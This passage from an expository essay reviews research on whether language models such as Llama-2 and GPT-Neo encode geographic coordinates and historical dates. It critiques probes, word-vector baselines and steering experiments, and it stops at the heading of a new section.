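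Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the network represents space as a "discretized hierarchical mesh" rather than as two plain coordinates or a set of labels. It would have reference points at several scales and represent each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. Strasbourg might be 42 per cent Paris and 58 per cent Munich, which gives 48.4° N, 7.7° E, very close to its true position. A country label would put it at the centre of France. Larger networks would have more reference points and finer scales, perhaps down to the neighbourhoods of a city. The mesh differs from a hierarchy of labels only in its graded weights, so towns near borders are a good test. Strasbourg and the neighbouring German town of Kehl should have almost the same position on a mesh, but would be hundreds of kilometres apart on a map made of country labels.

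### A line, a ring or a sphere

Davis's complaint about longitude, which Marcus published, was that its two ends don't join. A probe can produce such a line even from activations that close up into a ring. Let *x* be a place's longitude, running from −1 at the date line, through 0 at Greenwich, to 1 at the date line again. Suppose that the activations contain only waves that repeat after one trip around the world, so that places on either side of the date line have nearly the same activation. A weighted sum of these waves can still approximate *x*:

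$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

If places were spread evenly around the equator, the first wave alone would give an R² of 0.61, and ten waves would give 0.94. The large errors would all be near the date line, where few people live. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a similar series to prove that linear probes can recover positions from such waves. So a high R² for longitude is compatible with a ring, and Davis's objection applies to the probe but not necessarily to Llama-2.

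The same reasoning makes the continent test hard to interpret. Suppose the activations contain each place's exact position on a three-dimensional globe, and a researcher fits a longitude probe to places spread evenly along the equator from 0° to 180° E. The best weighted sum of the globe coordinates then puts Quito, whose true longitude is about 78° W, at about 75° E, an error of more than 150 degrees. When Barenholtz left out the Americas, the median error in longitude for Llama-2-7b was 152.5 degrees. Simple word vectors had errors of 142 to 145 degrees, so this result isn't evidence of a globe. But failure on a missing continent can't rule out a globe either, unless the researcher uses a target that suits one.

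Choosing a spherical target leads to the opposite problem. A probe fitted to points on a sphere will place its predictions roughly on a sphere even if the activations hold only country labels, because it will assign each country its average position on the globe. This objection applies to the globe recovered from Llama-3-8B in a LessWrong post and to the more realistic world map that *More than Correlation* obtained by fitting its probe with distances over the Earth's surface. Researchers may also choose a shape for convenience. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which studied networks trained on city coordinates, used a flat world so that linear probes could read it.

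Distances between activations provide evidence that does not depend on a probe's target. Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted their sky probe to points on a sphere, but they also separately measured how far apart the objects were along the eight directions in which the activations varied most. They then estimated how much each coordinate of two possible layouts, a sphere and a flat chart, contributed to those distances. The flat chart's coordinate that jumps where its two edges meet contributed nothing, while the spherical layout still fitted well. They also checked whether the layout might be three-dimensional, with distant stars further from the centre, and found no consistent relationship with distance from the Earth. Objects' distance from the centre depended more on what kind they were, with constellations further out than stars.

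Berdnikov and Liokumovich's result is the best evidence so far that language models arrange places on a sphere, but it covers objects in the sky, not places on Earth. It comes only from prompts about what lies near an object, and only from the eight strongest directions. They contrast their sphere with Gurnee and Tegmark's flat map of the Earth, but that map was flat because of the probe's target. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent distance test for places on Earth in a large language model.

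Time allows a cleaner comparison because months repeat and years do not. Karkada and colleagues found that the months form a ring in word vectors made from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Historical years form an open curve with ripples. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in the activations of GPT-2 small, almost perfectly in order (rank correlation above 0.99). In these cases, the layout forms a loop only for the dates that repeat. The plots come from principal components, so the researchers did not impose the shapes by fitting a probe to dates.

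The scale can be distorted, however. In Karkada and colleagues' word vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, probably because Wikipedia has so much about those years. *The Other Mind* (2025) found a more systematic distortion by averaging the activity of the 1,000 most time-sensitive neurons in each network for every year from 1525 to 2524. In large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the average dipped at a particular year and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. On such a scale, 2020 and 2024 are much further apart than 1620 and 1624. A linear probe fitted to calendar years would combine other directions to straighten the scale, so its predictions could hide the distortion. These experiments used years as numbers, and models may store the dates of people and works differently.

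Chu and colleagues grouped activations by similarity, without using any locations, and then coloured a map of London or Los Angeles by group. Compact patches on such a map cannot come from a probe. But they did this only after training the models on those cities, and the result depended on how they represented locations. With a format they call HASH, the text-only version of gpt-oss still had no well-organised spatial structure after training.

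### How much geography word counts contain

Researchers had recovered rough maps from text long before Llama-2. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of how often each word occurs in each document. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. In 2017, Michal Konkol and colleagues predicted the coordinates of cities from word vectors, lists of numbers fitted so that words with similar neighbours in text get similar lists. In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 did no better than word vectors at predicting city coordinates.

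Gurnee and Tegmark discounted these studies because they covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. The largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70b. This was a fair reason to try larger models, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own much longer lists. Barenholtz did, by averaging the vectors of the words in each name and fitting the same kind of probe. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death, with no neural network processing the names.

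Averaging gives two people called John Smith the same vector, and it ignores that "New" and "York" together name a city. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, fitted to predict the words around links to that article. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 places and 4,707 people in the test data that have an article vector.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
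|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For historical figures, the article vectors come close to Llama-2-7b. For places, they match Pythia-2.8b on R², but their median error is twice Pythia-2.8b's and more than three times Llama-2-7b's. Models with equal R² can have different median errors because R² depends mostly on the largest errors, whose size doesn't affect the median.

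Each model also has advantages in this comparison. Wikipedia2Vec is given the right article for each place and learned from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places, while Llama-2 has to work out from the tokens which place a name refers to. Llama-2 trained on far more text and has 4,096 numbers per activation, compared with 300 in the article vectors. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effects of training text, size and architecture.

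Barenholtz also looked at which words go with particular regions. The vectors of eastern place names tend to be closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and those of western ones to "ucla" and "purdue". Words associated with the south include "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words states a coordinate, and some have nothing to do with location, but a probe can combine thousands of these associations to estimate a latitude.

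Barenholtz tested how much Llama-2-7b shares with word vectors by subtracting from its activations everything the word vectors could linearly predict. R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, although the subtraction removed at most a third of the variation in the activations. Most of what the model and the word vectors share is the country or century a name belongs to.

### Why counting words produces a map

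Karkada and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They start from the probability *P<sub>ij</sub>* that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and compare it with what chance would give if the words were unrelated, *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*. For words that have a position *x* in time or space, they assume that the ratio depends only on the distance between the positions:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C\big(\text{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

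Translation symmetry means that shifting two words by the same distance doesn't change how often they occur together, relative to chance. March and May, for example, should occur together about as often, relative to chance, as August and October. In Wikipedia, this holds well for months and years, and the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between the two dates.

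Word vectors compress the table of these ratios, and Karkada and colleagues prove what the compressed version must look like. For points evenly spaced around a loop, with *x* running from −1 to 1, the coordinates of word *i* are, up to a common scale,

$$a_1\cos \pi x_i,\;\; a_1\sin \pi x_i,\;\; a_2\cos 2\pi x_i,\;\; a_2\sin 2\pi x_i,\;\dots \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

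σ measures how slowly co-occurrence fades with distance. The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. The later ones are faster waves, and they are weaker because *a<sub>n</sub>* shrinks as *n* grows. For years, which do not repeat, the waves have different frequencies and trace an open curve. A linear probe can add these waves together to form a straight scale of dates, and each further wave makes the result more precise. Karkada and colleagues tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the other 60.

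For geography, the theory predicts that the strongest directions in the activations vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. Karkada and colleagues compared this prediction with how word vectors, an embedding model and Gemma 2 2B represent the 48 contiguous US states. The patterns matched well by eye, although the researchers set aside Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names from the rest. The theory also accounts for the principal-component result that Gurnee and Tegmark took as a sign of explicit coordinates. If the strongest directions vary slowly across the map, a probe on a few of them should put places in rough order, and adding more directions should make the predicted coordinates more accurate.

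A second experiment shows that the ring does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues reset the counts for all pairs of months to chance level and rebuilt the word vectors. The months still formed a ring in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August", so such words can be used to recover the months' positions. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words such as "seven" were not. They suggest that the same argument applies to geography, where the regional words Barenholtz lists look as if they could play the role of the seasonal ones. A town could then acquire a position even if no text mentioned it alongside its neighbours.

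The assumption of symmetry is better supported for months than for places. Text about a country mostly mentions places in that country, so Strasbourg probably appears with Lyon more often, relative to chance, than with Stuttgart, which is much nearer. If such effects are strong, the activations would change abruptly at each border, in addition to varying in slow waves. The theory also describes fixed word vectors, whereas a language model adjusts a word's activation to its context. In Gemma 2 2B, the months formed a better ring in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month.

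### Does it matter that the text already contained the map?

These results strengthen the sceptics' argument that decodable coordinates don't show that Llama-2 has done more than count neighbouring words. They also support Li and colleagues' doubt about whether the network learned this structure or merely preserved structure already in the data.

Defenders can reply that every model gets its structure from its data. A surveyor's map is still a map, even though everything in it comes from measured angles and distances. The layout also has to be extracted from the text. Karkada and colleagues' vocabulary of 25,000 words gives a table of 625 million word pairs, which has to be compressed before the ring of months or the outline of the United States appears. If a transformer does this while learning to predict tokens, it has learned the layout in an ordinary sense of the word. A simpler method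 can learn it too, but that only shows how much geography people put into their writing.

Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. The reply succeeds if the question is whether a network contains a map, because a map's origin doesn't affect whether it is there. The objection succeeds if the question is whether Llama-2 goes beyond word statistics. According to Karkada and colleagues' theory, simple statistics produce coherent representations, which makes it hard to contrast "superficial statistics" with such representations, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. We would therefore expect a high probe score whether or not Llama-2 goes beyond word statistics.

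Although Middle-earth does not exist, Tolkien wrote about its places consistently enough for a program to recover their layout. A language model that learns from text where Vienna is also depends on writers agreeing with one another, but they agree because of where Vienna actually is. Comparing the model with word vectors cannot show whether this connection to the real city is enough for the model to refer to it.

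Two networks can learn from the same data and predict equally well while only one of them has an explicit map, at least on a small task. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small networks that learned to predict random walks on a grid. In one version the walker had to return to its starting point after 20 steps, in another it had to reach one of two end points, and in a third there were obstacles in the way. To predict the rest of a walk, a program needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken. Transformers computed these in their first attention stage, in a form that was almost the same in all three versions, and then converted them into a prediction for the next step. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, predicted equally well but had no separate stage that represented the position explicitly.

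Barenholtz suggests testing whether a large language model goes beyond word associations by using cases in which those associations conflict with the facts. A prompt might describe an invented town with a Spanish name, a cathedral and a plaza, then mention that it lies on an island in the Philippines. An average of the word vectors should place the town near Spain or Latin America. If the activation at the town's name decodes to somewhere near Manila, the network must have given the stated location more weight than the name's associations.

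## Does the model use its coordinates and dates?

Ernest Davis asked whether the rest of the network uses the decoded map. We cannot tell from probe scores, because anyone with an atlas can look up a place's latitude from its name, so any activation that differs from name to name contains the latitude in principle. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, note that probing can therefore only show how easy a property is to extract.

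A neuron or attention head in a later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation. Let *h* be the activation, *r* the weights of one such sum, and *d* a direction along which a researcher has moved the activation by an amount α:

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha d) = r \cdot h + \alpha\,(r \cdot d)$$

If *r* and *d* are at right angles, *r* · *d* is zero and the sum stays the same however large α is. A network could therefore encode latitude perfectly along *d* and have no component that responds to it. The latitude might be a by-product of something the network does use, such as the local language or climate. It might also be left over from an earlier stage, after attention heads have copied the information needed for the sentence from the name's last token.

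### Adding, removing and comparing

Researchers therefore change the activation while the model runs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what makes a model write in one language or another, sets out the two standard edits:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d \qquad\qquad h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here *d* has length one, Δ is the typical gap along *d* between the two languages, and μ is the average activation. The edit on the left, steering, pushes the activation along *d*. The edit on the right, ablation, replaces each example's value along *d* with the average and changes nothing else. If ablating a latitude direction harms answers about latitude but not other answers, the latitude answers depended on that direction. If steering north moves the model's answers north, some later component uses that direction.

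Any large enough push to a network's activations can change its output, so a change means little without a control. The usual control is a push of the same length in a random direction. In 2,048 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a typical dot product of about 0.02 between unit vectors. A random push therefore barely changes anything the network uses, which makes it a fairly weak control. A push along a direction the network uses for another purpose would be a harder test.

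Experiments that switch off attention heads need similar care. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* compares switching off the chosen heads with switching off 20 sets of random heads, matched by layer and by how much each head normally contributes. It chooses the heads using four-fifths of the examples and tests them on the rest, so chance patterns in the test data can't affect the choice.

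Even a well-controlled effect may come from changing one entry in a list of facts. If the network has a map, moving Lyon on it should change the city's distances, directions and neighbours together. An experiment that records a single answer can show that the network uses some information, but it gives little evidence about whether the network has a map.

### Single neurons in Llama-2-7b

Each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7b uses its input weights to compute a number from the activation, then adds its output weights, scaled by that number, to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched the model's MLP neurons, about 350,000 in all, for ones whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons predicted location or date fairly well for every type of entity in the data. No one had trained the neurons on coordinates, so the network must use directions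 close to the probe's in some way.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested a neuron in Llama-2-7b (neuron 3610 in layer 19) whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of works. They gave the model a sentence saying that a given work by a given creator "was written in 19", so that the next token would be the digit for the decade. They then held the neuron at a series of fixed values on every token and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing only this neuron changed the predicted digit for one famous song, one film and one book. For comparison, they repeated the test on nine other neurons in the layer.

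This is good evidence that the neuron can affect a stated decade, in one type of sentence and for three works, but the experiment tested only that output. It would be more informative to know whether the model, now dating a song to the 1950s, also placed it before the Beatles' first record when comparing the two.

In a second experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark held one neuron at a time at zero while Llama-2-7b read Wikipedia articles. They tested two space neurons and two time neurons, and for each they listed the ten passages where the model's loss on the next token rose most. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a rise of 2 divides that probability by about 7.

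For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate. In seven of them, the correct token was a code from the Köppen classification, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For the other space neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five passages, including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In two more, it was "Western" or "Southern".

The climate codes are the more interesting result, because climate depends on latitude but isn't a statement of position. A neuron that helps predict them might be passing latitude to a part of the network that uses it to work out something else. But a label for "tropical place" would work equally well, as would a label for "European place" in the other case. Neither result requires the model to represent position as varying smoothly across the map.

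The results for time neurons are harder to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark zeroed neuron 3610, which had shifted the decade in their first experiment, and looked at the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. The next token was a digit of a year in only two of them, and part of a song or album title in six others. The model may use a song's period to narrow down possible titles, or the neuron may respond to something about popular music that happens to vary with date.

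A list of the ten worst cases also cannot show how much the neuron matters on average, or whether zeroing an ordinary neuron in the same layer would produce an equally tidy list. Gurnee and Tegmark regard single neurons as a lower bound on what the network represents, because networks tend to spread a feature over many neurons. They call their neuron results strong evidence that the model uses these features. In their discussion, however, they conjecture "but do not show" that the features underlie a causal world model used for inference.

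### Moving cities in GPT-Neo

*More than Correlation* (Chen et al., December 2023) tested whether language models use their internal representations of geography. The study covered GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and DeBERTa-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in missing words. Chen and her colleagues took cities from the 100 countries with the most entries in a database, and added each city's district to its name to distinguish, for example, London in England from London in Ontario.

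They first compared distances without fitting a probe, a method called representational similarity analysis. For each country, they ranked the others by how far away they really are and by how different their activations were, then measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average correlation was between 0.20 and 0.21 for all three measures of the difference between activations. A value of 0.2 means that the two rankings agree on about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Chen and colleagues call this correlation high in their introduction, but concede in the body of the paper that the findings are not very robust or conclusive.

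Their probes gave clearer maps, especially when they measured errors as distances over a sphere. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, they found that nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones, with the larger gain on GPT-Neo.

The probes also served as tools for editing. A probe's error changes as the activation changes, and its gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Chen and colleagues moved the activation step by step against this gradient, so that the decoded position came closer to the city's true location:

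$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f(h_t),\, y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *f* is the probe, *y* is the true location and 𝓛 is the probe's error. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it moves the decoded position away from *y*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and edited an earlier layer. The classifier became more accurate as the decoded position approached the true one and less accurate as it moved away, while random noise made no difference. Steering Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the answer. The experiment shows that the edit's effect reaches the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo uses the edited information, because the classifier isn't part of the model.

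In the more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. They asked it to complete a sentence naming the country in which a city lies, and edited the twelfth-layer activation of the last token of the city's name. After 80 steps towards the true location, accuracy had risen by 0.0018, or about two more correct answers per thousand, and the share of cities with the right country among the top five predictions had risen by 0.0035. After 80 steps in the opposite direction, both measures had fallen to nearly zero.

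Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny improvement to GPT-Neo already being close to the best it could do. That seems unlikely. The two measures fell by about 0.50 and 0.70, to nearly zero, so GPT-Neo got only about half of the countries right before the edits. If it used the decoded position to work out a city's country, correcting that position should have fixed many of its wrong answers.

The collapse in the other direction has a simple mechanical explanation. For a linear probe with weights *w*, squared error and a single coordinate, each step away from the truth multiplies the error *e*:

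$$e_{t+1} = \big(1 + 2\lVert w\rVert^2\big)\,e_t$$

If each step increases the error by 5 per cent, 80 steps multiply it by about 50. An error of 5 degrees in a city's latitude then becomes 250 degrees, which gives a latitude that does not exist. The activation may by then be unlike any that the later layers received in training. Steps towards the truth shrink the error, so those edits stay small. To tell whether the model uses the coordinates or was damaged by the edits, Chen and colleagues would have needed random pushes as large as the ones away from the truth, but they report a random control only for their own classifier.

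### A point on a map, or a country label?

There is another way to read the edits, even where they worked. Suppose that GPT-Neo stores only a label for each city's country. As with Gurnee and Tegmark's imaginary network of labels, the probe's weight for a country's label is then the average latitude or longitude of that country. An edit towards a new position changes the label for country *c* roughly in proportion to

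$$\Delta\varphi\,\varphi_c + \Delta\lambda\,\lambda_c$$

where Δφ and Δλ are the changes in latitude and longitude that the edit aims for, and φ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>c</sub> are the country's average coordinates. From Tokyo to Buenos Aires, Δφ is about −70 and Δλ about −198. The formula gives roughly 15,300 for Argentina and −29,900 for Japan, so Argentina's label rises and Japan's falls. This is the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, and it doesn't require a map.

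The two readings imply different results for other countries. The formula gives about 18,600 for Mexico and 13,400 for Uruguay, so in a network of labels the edit should favour Mexico. On a map, Uruguay should gain far more, because it lies just across the river from Buenos Aires, while Mexico is over 7,000 kilometres away. Chen and colleagues report that scores rose on the left of the world map, including South America, which is compatible with both readings. Edits made with the spherical probes raised the DeBERTa classifier's accuracy by a further 0.025. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has information about the real shape of the Earth, but the spherical probe also separated countries more cleanly, so its edits may have carried more information about the country.

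All the evidence in the paper concerns country names, which a model may store as separate attributes. Chen and colleagues did not ask the edited model how far Tokyo was from Lima or which cities were near Tokyo.

### Later births and later songs

In 2024, Heinzerling and Inui edited language models' representations of several properties of people and places, and checked whether changing one property disturbed the others. In their main experiments, they asked Llama-2-13b direct questions, such as the year of a person's birth. They then used partial least squares regression to find a few directions in the activations that varied strongly with the model's answers and could predict them. Seven directions out of 5,120 predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. They shifted the activations along one direction at a time, over five neighbouring layers, and repeated the question.

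Before any editing, Llama-2-13b correctly gave 1902 as the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. As Heinzerling and Inui shifted the model's activations further along one direction, its answer became 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. When they shifted them the opposite way, it fell to 1882 and then 1880. The answers moved in the right order but in jumps. When they edited the population of the German town of Zittau, the model's answer went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, figures that probably come from texts about China and the whole Earth.

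For 100 people or places per property, the rank correlation between the strength of the push and the model's answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.55 for longitude. Longitude is harder because its scale breaks at the date line.

Pushing a person's birth later also moved the model's answer for the year of death later, with a correlation of 0.68. A coherent timeline would produce this shift, but many pushes also moved properties that they should have left alone. In Llama-2-13b, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property that Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2-7b it was 0.65 and 0.53, so the intended effect was only slightly stronger than the side effects.

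Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general direction from small numbers to large ones, which it interprets as a year or a population depending on the question. The larger model seems to combine a general direction with more specific ones. Pushing a model towards larger numbers would raise both the year of birth and the year of death, even if the model didn't link the two dates. The rank correlations can't rule this out, because they show only that two answers rose together. If the model used a timeline, moving a person's birth 27 years later should move their death by roughly 27 years and leave the elevation of their birthplace unchanged.

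Heinzerling and Inui point out that some of the side effects could reflect real relationships. For example, high places tend to have fewer people. But such patterns hold across many places, and moving one town uphill would not drastically reduce its population.

In 2026, Alexander Modell, a mathematician at Imperial College London, steered the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama-2-7b, in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*. His probe does not fix latitude or calendar year as the quantity to predict. It searches for whichever smooth functions of the date are easiest to read out with a weighted sum, then estimates the curve that the activations follow as the date changes. He wrote this curve as φ(*z*), with one point for each date *z*, and steered by adding a multiple of the point for the target year:

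$$x \leftarrow x + 100\,\varphi(z)$$

Modell applied this to 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, at each of the 32 layers and for 70 target years. He then measured the probability the model gave to years within two years of the target. There was no reason to expect the unedited model to favour those years. The edits worked best at layers 8 and 14, and their effect depended heavily on the target year. Modell describes them as having "some success" at steering the model's answers. The model still answered with a valid year about as often as before, except when he steered it to the 1950s.

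The factor of 100 calls for some caution. The curve estimates how far activations normally shift with the date, so the push is far larger than any natural difference between two works. Modell compared the results with an unedited run, not with equally large random pushes. Still, a random push would be unlikely to produce the right year for so many targets. The experiment shows that the information affects the stated date, which is again a single output. He also fitted a two-dimensional surface to American places but did not steer along it.

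In Llama-2-7b, dates stay about equally decodable throughout the second half of the layers, but steering at the title's last token became much less effective after layer 15 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The model therefore no longer uses the date at that token in the later layers, presumably because attention heads have already copied the relevant information from it. Gurnee and Tegmark's best-known scores come from 60 per cent of the way through the network, which is around layer 19 in Llama-2-7b. A probe at that depth may be decoding information that the rest of the network no longer uses.

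### Comparing two people or two places

Comparing two people or places tests more than stating a date, because the model must relate one to the other. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B whether one person was born or died before another, and whether one place had a higher latitude than another. They used only people and places whose year or latitude the model had already stated correctly. A latitude counted as correct if it matched in whole degrees. The table gives the model's accuracy with the best of ten wordings.

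| Property | States the value | Compares two values |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 72.3% | 75.6% |
| Year of death | 67.0% | 74.8% |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on the comparisons, so the model was barely better than chance at saying which of two latitudes was higher, even though it could give both numbers. This is what we would expect if it had a list of coordinates but no working way to compare them. But accuracy on birth comparisons ranged from 50.0 to 75.6 per cent depending on the wording, so the yes-or-no question may explain part of the trouble with latitude.

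El-Shangiti and colleagues then edited the second name in each pair, pushing its activation along the direction that best predicted the property. They compared how often this changed the answer with how often a push in a random direction did. For births and deaths, the edit changed clearly more answers than the random push. The gap was narrower for latitude, and they concede that the direction may not matter for that property. As in Modell's experiment, edits stopped working after about the first half of the layers. They found similar results for births in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

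The birth and death results are the best sign in these experiments that a language model uses a stored date for more than stating it. A change to one person's date altered an answer about two people. However, the measure counts every flip, whichever way it goes:

$$EI = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\big[f(x_i) \neq f'(x_i)\big]$$

Here *f* is the original answer and *f*′ is the answer after the edit. Moving the second person's birth later should change some "no" answers to "yes", and never the reverse. An edit that only made the model less certain would flip answers in both directions, and the measure would count all of those flips. The model also answered only one kind of question about each property. A stronger test would edit one person's birth date and check that their order changed relative to everyone born between the old and new dates, and relative to no one else.

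### Years that appear in the prompt

Some experiments test how a model uses a year that it reads, rather than how it recalls the date of a name. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identifies attention heads that help recall facts that change over time. Switching off one head in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat lowered accuracy on such facts from 22.4 to 19.8 per cent, while accuracy on unchanging facts stayed at about 62.7 per cent. Switching off a head in another model lowered accuracy on changing facts from 35.4 to 26.0 per cent, again with no loss on unchanging facts. These heads seem to help match a fact to its period, but the results don't show whether the model represents periods in order along a line or treats each year as a separate key.

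*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found a small set of directions that carries the year a model treats as the present. This year determines whether the model should write about an event in the past or future tense. Copying the activation's values along those directions from one prompt to another changed the verb tense to match. This goes a little further than changing a stated date, because tense is a consequence of the year.

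The same study then copied the values from four-digit numbers that were not dates. In the early layers, this still produced the predicted tense more than 90 per cent of the time. The directions therefore represent any number that looks like a year, whether or not it is a date. Comparing two such numbers would be enough to choose the tense, without any representation of history.

### Steering along a curve

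The edits to places described so far all push the activation in a straight line or follow a probe's gradient. If positions lie along a curve, a straight path between two of them passes through activations that the network doesn't normally produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

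Researchers averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, then drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities. The curves form loops for days and months but stay open for letters and ages. The distance between two answers along one curve closely tracked the distance along the other, with a correlation of 0.999 for ages and 0.89 for months. The correlation was much weaker for straight-line distances between activations, at 0.36 for ages and 0.53 for months.

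Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the activation with points along a path from one answer to another. When the path followed the activation curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the values in between, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On a straight path, probability jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any of the days. They also searched for activations that would make the output change in order, and the paths they found bent along the curve.

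This shows that the order of the days affects the model's output and isn't just visible in a plot. But the edits are made at layer 28 of 32, when the model has nearly finished working out its answer, and they change only that answer. The experiment involved no real places or historical dates. Its main lesson for geography is that an edit along the right surface might move a city sensibly where a straight-line edit fails.

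One experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues comes closer to testing for a map. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid. With enough of the list, the model predicts words from squares next to the current one. They fitted a surface to the activations and found that moving the activations along one direction of the surface shifted the model's predictions across the grid, but not up or down. Because the model predicts neighbouring squares, changing the position changed several related predictions together. However, the layout came from the prompt, not from anything the model had learned about the world.

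*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the relative positions of objects described in a sentence. Steering produced the intended relation in 74 per cent of 600 cases, with a rate of 100 per cent for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5 per cent for "behind". Because the edit was at the last token, just before the model answered, it could have made a particular word more likely without moving an object in any internal scene, much as the edits to Tokyo could have made certain country names more likely.

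### Do the model's mistakes match the probe's?

Davis proposes checking whether a model's wrong answers match the cities the probe misplaces, which requires no editing. Heinzerling and Inui had almost the same idea for dates, which they left as an open question in 2024. They asked whether a model answers "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" correctly when the two names are in the right order along the birth-year direction, and wrongly when they are not.

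Heinzerling and Inui's own regression comes fairly close to this, because they fitted it to the model's answers instead of the true values. If the model gave 1850 as the birth year of someone born in 1870, the regression's target was 1850. A high R² means that the activations predict the model's answers. But when an answer is correct, predicting it is the same as predicting the truth, so only the wrong answers can distinguish the two, and they do not report a separate score for those.

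The data from El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that a probe can make errors that the model doesn't make in its answers. Their comparisons included only places whose latitude Llama-3-8B could state to the degree. Yet the R² of their regression on the activations only "exceeds 0.8", which is compatible with errors of several degrees. The model evidently had more accurate information about those places than the regression recovered from five directions in its activations. This supports Davis's suspicion that the decoded map is not the source of the model's answers, at least when the question is about a single latitude. The model might still use the less accurate decoded positions when it compares two places without stating their latitudes.

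The model's errors on comparison questions could help show whether it uses the decoded dates, but El-Shangiti and colleagues dropped the pairs that the model got wrong before fitting their regression, and they list the lack of an error analysis as a limitation. Someone repeating the experiment could keep those pairs and check whether a probe on the model's activations also puts them in the wrong order. Both the model and the probe would have trouble ordering two people born a year apart, so the check would have to compare pairs with the same true gap. If the model were wrong more often on pairs that the probe reversed than on equally close pairs that the probe ordered correctly, that would be evidence that the model was using the decoded dates.

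## Can the model combine locations and dates, and take in new ones?

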